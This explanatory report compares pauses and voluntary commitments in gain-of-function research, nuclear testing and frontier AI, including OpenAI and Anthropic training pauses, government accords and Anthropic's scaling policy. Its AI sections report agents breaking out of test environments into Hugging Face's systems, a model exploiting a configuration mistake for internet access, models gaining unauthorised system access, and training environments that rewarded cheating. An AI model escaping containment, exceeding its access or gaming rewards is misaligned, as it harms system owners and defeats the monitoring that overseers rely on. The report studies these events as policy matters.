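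The third pause began in October 2014, when the White House, after several accidents at federal laboratories, stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading among mammals. NIH identified 21 existing projects that the pause might affect and later exempted 10 of them. Officials could enforce the pause through grant applications, but it did not cover privately or foreign-funded research. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

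Under that framework, the panel had reviewed only a handful of projects by early 2023, and the government's biosecurity advisers recommended covering more research. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. The United States had gone from a pause to a review system and back to a pause, and ending the second pause depended on officials finishing the overdue policy.

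### Two pauses in nuclear testing

In 1958, the United States and Britain offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year while they negotiated a ban with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped too. Large explosions were easy to detect from fallout and ground vibrations, but experts disagreed about whether instruments could detect small underground ones. The pause also left unclear what counted as a test. American scientists secretly ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. Their government had decided that these experiments were too small to count as tests.

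At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear tests, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, exploded a bomb two days later and set off more than 50 in just over two months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks. No agreement replaced the moratorium until 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

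In October 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests. After that, the government could carry out up to 15 tests by September 1996 and then none, unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the pause in July 1993 on the understanding that other countries would also refrain from testing. China tested a bomb that October, but Clinton extended the pause in 1994 and 1995. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the United States had still not resumed explosive testing by the end of 2025.

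A rival's test therefore ended the first moratorium but not the second. By 1993 the Cold War was over and the United States had the results of more than 1,000 earlier tests. It also paid its weapons laboratories to check ageing bombs with computer simulations and smaller experiments, which gave the people most likely to demand new tests another way to do their jobs.

| Pause | Who had to stop | Could anyone check? | What ended it | What replaced it |
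|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists worldwide, by request | Only informally | A planned meeting | Guidelines tied to NIH funding |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | The researchers who signed | Only informally | The researchers' own judgement | National funding rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Researchers with US federal money | Yes, through grants | A new review framework | Review of a few projects |
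| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments | Yes for large explosions | Soviet resumption | Nothing until the 1963 treaty |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | The US government | Yes for large explosions | Still in force at the end of 2025 | Simulations and smaller experiments |

Three of these pauses began with a stated length (60 days, one year, and nine months), and all three lasted longer. They were easy to extend because the people who had stopped could just not start again, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires if no one acts. The flu researchers could extend their pause by not resuming their experiments. The 1992 law allowed some tests after the nine months but required none, so Clinton could continue the pause without a vote. This also meant that those who had stopped were free to restart whenever they chose.

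### The six-month pause that no leading lab adopted

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and asked governments to impose one if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading lab adopted the pause, and no government imposed one. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

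Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have done part of what the signatories wanted for its own reasons, but it had promised nothing and outsiders had no way to check. Unlike Berg's group, which had mostly asked people like themselves to stop, the 2023 signatories were mostly asking other people, who were competing for a very large market.

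Three years later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop first, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting.

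Anthropic took a similar position. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June it proposed a pause, but only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped together and others could verify it, according to an analysis from Fudan University. These conditions protect a company from being the only one to stop, but they also allow one important lab to prevent the pause by refusing to join.

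### Two halts on sales

Amazon did stop alone, with a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. It announced the moratorium on 10 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", which removed the end date without setting a condition for ending it. Microsoft had set such a condition in 2020, when it promised not to sell facial recognition to US police until a national law governed it.

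The halt cost Amazon little because police sales were a tiny part of its business. It was also narrower than it sounded. In early 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition. Amazon replied that the halt covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach. Only Amazon and its customers could see which features the FBI was using.

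The White House halted the sale of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that an order on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using them, citing a published technique for getting around Fable's safety controls. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign-born staff, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, already known weaknesses, and sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate.

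According to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the models were off the market for twenty days. Anyone with an account could check this by trying to use them, but customers cannot check a pause in training this way because those models are not yet on sale.

### OpenAI and Anthropic stop some of their training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI found evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed the company to pause development at that level. The two-week pause in training was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

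OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses that ended in different ways. Right after the break-in, the company stopped its research clusters from running advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, during which the company strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until smaller runs had produced "more evidence of alignment".

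OpenAI did not define how much evidence would be enough for the largest run. Its condition for many Astra workloads was easier to apply because they could resume once the company had moved them to environments that met its new security standard. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the rules for resuming were changing while the company decided when to resume.

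One of the new safeguards was a rule for future pauses. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The trigger is clear and the deadline is short, but staff can still end the pause themselves, and outsiders would not normally see it.

OpenAI had to stop again in September, when an internal research model used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after adding safeguards and barring internet access during training of its most advanced models. It announced this on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

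Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month in April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Some of the environments rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after fixing them. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

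After Anthropic found in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic kept some closed until staff could review them by hand or install a better monitoring tool. Conditions like these are harder to interpret loosely than a general promise to wait until training is safe, because someone can check whether a particular task is done. But the public learned of the April freeze only months after it had ended.

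Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the changes of pace "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies. He also told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls, which they should have used the extra time to develop.

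### Anthropic's measures of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further restraints at the end of November. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. The company would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous uses. Finally, it would start a trial in which staff would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

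Amodei said Anthropic was delaying pretraining to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

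In September, Amodei (2026) made the broader argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced so quickly since the summer that companies had to slow down so risk prevention could keep up. But Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The hope is that visible restraint at one company will lead job candidates and customers to expect the same of its competitors.

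*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after news of the delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost the company. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. That move may matter more than the six-week delay, since a pause reduces risk only if people use the time.

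The table lists how each AI pause ends and who decides.

| Pause | Date or exit condition? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|
| The pause proposed in 2023 | Date: at least six months from the start | Nobody; it never began |
| Amazon's halt on police use | Date at first; neither since May 2021 | Amazon |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Neither announced; it lasted twenty days | The US government |
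| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Exit condition: stronger test environments and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Exit condition: more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September halt | Exit condition: extra safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Exit condition: manual review or better monitoring | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Both: January at the earliest, if progress is satisfactory | Anthropic |
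| Anthropic's halt on general release | Exit condition: better misuse filters | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Date: 14 days after training each new frontier model | Anthropic |

The companies that paused training also decided when to resume it. One advantage is that their staff know the most about the models and can resume as soon as a problem is fixed. The flu researchers decided when to end their pause too, but they were waiting for governments to write rules, and anyone could see whether a government had done so. Nobody outside Anthropic can readily tell whether its filters are good enough, or whether the company would have judged them differently if a competitor had just released a better model.

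The 14-day wait leaves less room for judgement once it has started, but Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment. The commitment that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* includes no end date for the trial and no result that would make the wait permanent.

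### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, as Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. That is about one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay.

The estimate is so low because it assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Staff can keep testing ideas and improving their methods during the six weeks, then use what they learned when the large run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure also leaves out the benefit Amodei emphasised. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

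The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply repeatedly. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

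*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) got similar results for a later milestone, superintelligence, which a 14-day wait would delay by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose less than the full length of each wait because they could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models in a runaway phase. Six 14-day waits would delay research by at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

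These estimates agree partly because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so they are not independent confirmation. The model also has to predict how much AI will speed up research at ability levels nobody has yet observed. Still, Gould and Bostock's comparison with Amodei's own goal is useful. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and in their results even the 60-day wait gains much less time than that.

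### What it would take to check a training pause

A pause on AI training is harder to verify than a ban on large nuclear tests, which governments can detect from another continent, because a training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre. For a pause imposed by the US government, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare capacity idle. Auditors with extensive access inside each company could then check how it used its machines without having to decide whether an experiment was about safety or capabilities. Companies could keep earning money, which would reduce the pressure to end the pause early.

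The proposal has gaps, some of which its authors point out. A company could produce large amounts of training data before the pause and use the data as soon as the pause ended. Its researchers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A company might ask a customer to generate training data and send it back, so the proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the limits on computing power, but the group would prefer auditors as well.

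## Promises AI companies made to governments

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause training and when to resume. They and other developers have also made promises to governments, in Washington in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and in Washington and Paris in the autumn of 2026. A government can publicly remind a company of such a promise but has no direct way to enforce it.

### Why companies make promises and may stop keeping them

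A company may make a voluntary commitment because it wants to reassure customers and staff, or because it already planned to do the work. It may also hope to make a law less likely, and this motive weakens when the law becomes unlikely for other reasons.

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, and that visible voluntary action by the whole industry would halve that chance. The action then saves the company 20 on average, so the company comes out ahead if keeping its promises costs 10. If an election lowers the law's chance of passing to 10%, the same action saves only 5, and the company would do better to stop. With these figures, keeping the promises saves the company money only while the law would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of passing.

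Each company also has a reason to leave the work to others. If six companies contribute equally to making the law less likely, each company's effort costs it 10 but saves it only about 3. All six would be better off if everyone kept the promises, yet each would gain by quietly doing less. Each still has a reason to sign, because signing costs little and legislators notice it immediately.

Evidence from US pollution fits the idea that the threat of stricter laws prompts companies to act voluntarily. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster between 1988 and 1992 in states where environmental groups had more members, which made the threat more credible. The study could not fully rule out the effect of other differences between states.

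### How the chemical industry regulated itself

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme meant partly to restore public trust and head off stricter laws. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but in the early years the association did not require outside audits or expel members that fell short.

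Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions that US factories of similar size in the same industry had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by how harmful it is. Member companies polluted more than comparable non-members. After the programme began, members improved no faster, and the estimates suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the sake of its reputation and leave the effort to others.

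Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran also found in later work that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but they estimated in a 2013 study that membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds, possibly because an explosion is expensive for the company that causes it, whether or not a law requires precautions. By the same logic, an AI company has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, but fewer reasons to publish test results that make a product look dangerous.

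*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial sites that had promised the government they would police their own compliance with environmental law. The sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. A threat may therefore be enough to get companies to sign, but officials have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

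### The White House commitments of July 2023

AI companies made their first major promises to a government when new rules seemed likely. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight commitments. It also said that President Biden was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

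The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming, before major releases. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Finally, they promised to report what their models can and can't do, prioritise research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

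The companies "intend" these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the text OpenAI reprinted. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a law firm's note from that summer, called it an open question when federal regulators would write such rules. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced models.

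Read literally, the term means the promises are still in effect, and a company that finds them inconvenient has no expiry date to wait for. But the word "intend" makes it easier for the company to stop keeping them, because an intention can change. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it left office in January 2025.

The term is also unclear about what happens if only one jurisdiction regulates, or if regulation covers only some of the issues. The EU's rules for general-purpose models overlap with some of the promises, and California and New York have since turned others into legal duties. The commitments don't specify a jurisdiction, so a company could argue that these laws have replaced parts of its promise to the White House. It would have a weaker argument for dropping the promises that no law covers.

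The scope of the promises changed within two months. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best, such as GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. This suited the new signers, many of which were well behind the leaders and might never have released a model that the July wording covered. But it also softened some duties, requiring companies to consider dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as their contracts allowed.

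Even a company that kept every promise could release a dangerous model. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the commitments don't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. For example, they don't require anyone to brief senior managers on the results before a launch.

### The executive order that ended before the promises

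Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their promises. The order made parts of those promises mandatory. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists red-teaming and reporting requirements among the order's measures for developers.

The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and its red-teaming results. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department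 proposed a permanent rule that would have required such reports every quarter.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. This ended the instruction to collect the reports, although the 1950 law remains and a later president could use it again. The order had also directed many agencies to write guidance and study risks, and the documents they had already published did not disappear. But developers were no longer under a standing federal requirement to disclose their safety test results.

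The voluntary commitments outlasted the order because revoking it did not cancel them. If a company had treated the order as regulation "covering substantially the same issues" and declared its promises on testing and security complete in 2023, it would have had neither a promise nor a legal duty on either from January 2025. The duration term does not revive a promise if the law that replaced it is repealed.

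After refusing to sign an earlier version in May 2026 out of concern about competition with China, Trump issued an order that lets developers choose whether to give the government their most advanced models for a security review before release, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their test results.

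### How much the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Using only what the 16 companies had made public up to 31 December 2024, they gave each company one point per indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and none otherwise.

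The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which was scored on cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and restricting staff access. The average there was 17%, and only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored above zero.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. All six members were among the seven original signers, and each scored at least 60%. Given the overall average, the other ten companies can't have averaged more than about 47%. Early signers may have taken the promises more seriously, but they also had larger safety teams, more to disclose, and commitments that suited them better. Wang and colleagues point out that some later signers mostly don't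 build models, so a promise to guard model weights means little for them.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might, for example, keep its security methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Companies with high scores might have done the same work without signing. The vague wording also makes the commitments easier to meet. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, observed that a scheme for rewarding people who report flaws could exclude many problems with the models themselves and still arguably comply.

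The study also measured disclosure at a single moment, so it can't show whether companies' compliance declined over time. Its evidence ends three weeks before Trump revoked the executive order. If companies have less incentive to keep promises when the threat of regulation recedes, any decline would have come mostly after that date. Researchers could check by rescoring the same companies on the same 30 indicators, though some scores may have fallen because companies disclosed less, even if they were just as careful.

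Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months. The government did not ask for such a report in 2023.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

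The leading developers had little left to do to meet the deadline. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, cites a framework the company had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul, and Anthropic's was older. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the ten days or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline affected when they acted and perhaps whether they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. At least eight of the 20 signers had therefore missed the deadline, and they faced no penalty.

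The deadline applied only to publishing a framework, which outsiders could easily check. The commitments set no date for checking whether companies followed their frameworks. They allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, but require them to explain publicly what they changed and why. Of all these promises, this requirement comes closest to a rule against weakening safety measures without notice, although each company decides what counts as a good enough reason.

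Political attention had also shifted by the deadline. The Paris summit's organisers put more emphasis on investment and adoption than their predecessors had. In a speech there, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Companies had signed in Seoul to show governments they took the risks seriously, but the American government was now more worried about slowing them down than about the risks.

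### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about a page long.

The accord calls for what it describes as four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should make sure the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should assess it too. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

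The long extracts from the accord in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) include no end date, review date or withdrawal procedure. They say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the companies commit to the steps whether or not that happens. Unlike the 2023 promises, which were meant to end when law replaced them, these are meant to continue even after such a law passes.

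The accord is also hard to explain with the theory that companies make promises to avoid regulation, because Trump was resisting calls for new federal safety rules when they signed. Signing required little change, since the companies already followed several of the practices. They also faced pressure from states, customers and a worried public, and each had reasons to stay on good terms with the president. If those were the main motives, companies may stop paying for thorough audits once the accord is out of the news.

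The signers have since added some dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, but it will be harder to tell how much the auditor can examine. The company will also be paying for the work.

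### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed it. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

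Developers promise to disclose the abilities, limits and known risks of their models. They also promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which goes beyond the published terms of the September accord. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The signers also promise to comply strictly with the safety standards of national authorities, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have none.

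The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on, but contains no assessment of whether companies kept them. It has no terms on duration, review or withdrawal, and its signers did not agree on common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration for lacking means of enforcement.

The list of signers shows why a withdrawal term would be useful. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, names six countries and ten companies and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan, without explanation. The omission may be a clerical error. But if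 a company did withdraw, the declaration would not require the company or any government to say so.

| Promise | Companies | When does it end? | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | When regulation covers substantially the same issues | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first, 20 later | No end date; companies must explain changes publicly | Publish a framework by February 2025 |
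| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | No end date in the published extracts; continues even if law follows | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 or 10, depending on the list | No term | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four promises. A new promise gives officials and journalists something more recent to ask about, though it does not cancel the older ones.

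### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a step toward law. Governments can agree them with companies in weeks, and legislators can watch companies try out a practice before deciding whether to require it. In 2023 OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. A company that already keeps a promise also has less reason to oppose a law requiring the same thing, because the law would add little to what it already does and would bind competitors that had promised nothing.

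Critics worry that promises take the place of law. Officials can point to a signing ceremony as evidence that they have dealt with a problem, and then face less pressure to do more. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that society can't rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and will eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

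The events of 2023 suggest that the companies' voluntary promises were more a step toward government rules than a substitute for them. The White House announced the promises and the plan for an executive order together, and the order followed within months. The order ended because a president who opposed it won an election, and there is little sign that the promises made it easier to revoke. They may have made legislation seem less urgent to Congress, but Congress also failed to pass AI laws on subjects that the promises didn't cover.

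The 2026 accord looks more like a substitute for regulation. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the year's safety failures. Its signers disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. It is less clear what the accord displaced, since a president who opposed new rules might otherwise have done nothing. That may depend on whether Congress takes up the accord's line about writing the four layers into law. The accord sets no date for doing so and makes nobody responsible for it.

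## How Anthropic's safety policy changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic signed all four of those promises to governments, but its most detailed safety obligations are in a document it wrote for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and kept the old ones online, with notes on what had changed. In May 2026 its policy page also had redlines, which are copies that mark every edit, for four smaller revisions but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites. Readers have to compare the texts themselves to find out what those two removed.

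### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) organised version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired certain dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights.

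The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to meet these requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To notice a dangerous model in time, Anthropic committed to testing for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just below the warning point at one test, its effective compute could therefore quadruple before the next and still be a third below the dangerous level.

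Version 1.0 had one explicit exception. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only after consulting governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote on how to measure a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

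### A broader exception and a longer test interval

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024 and kept the promise to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it couldn't find any, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would not train an equally capable or stronger model until the required security was in place.

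Under a new footnote, however, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another leading developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

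The 2023 exception required a reckless actor, an imminent catastrophe and prior consultation with governments. Under the 2024 clause, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could be enough for Anthropic to lower its own, and the company could approach the government afterward. The competitor clause is not among the eleven changes that Anthropic listed in the changelog as most notable.

The clause has a reasonable basis, because one company's restraint prevents little harm if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But Anthropic would decide whether a competitor's safeguards were equivalent. If several companies adopt such clauses, as OpenAI did in 2025, one careless developer could allow all of them to drop their safeguards.

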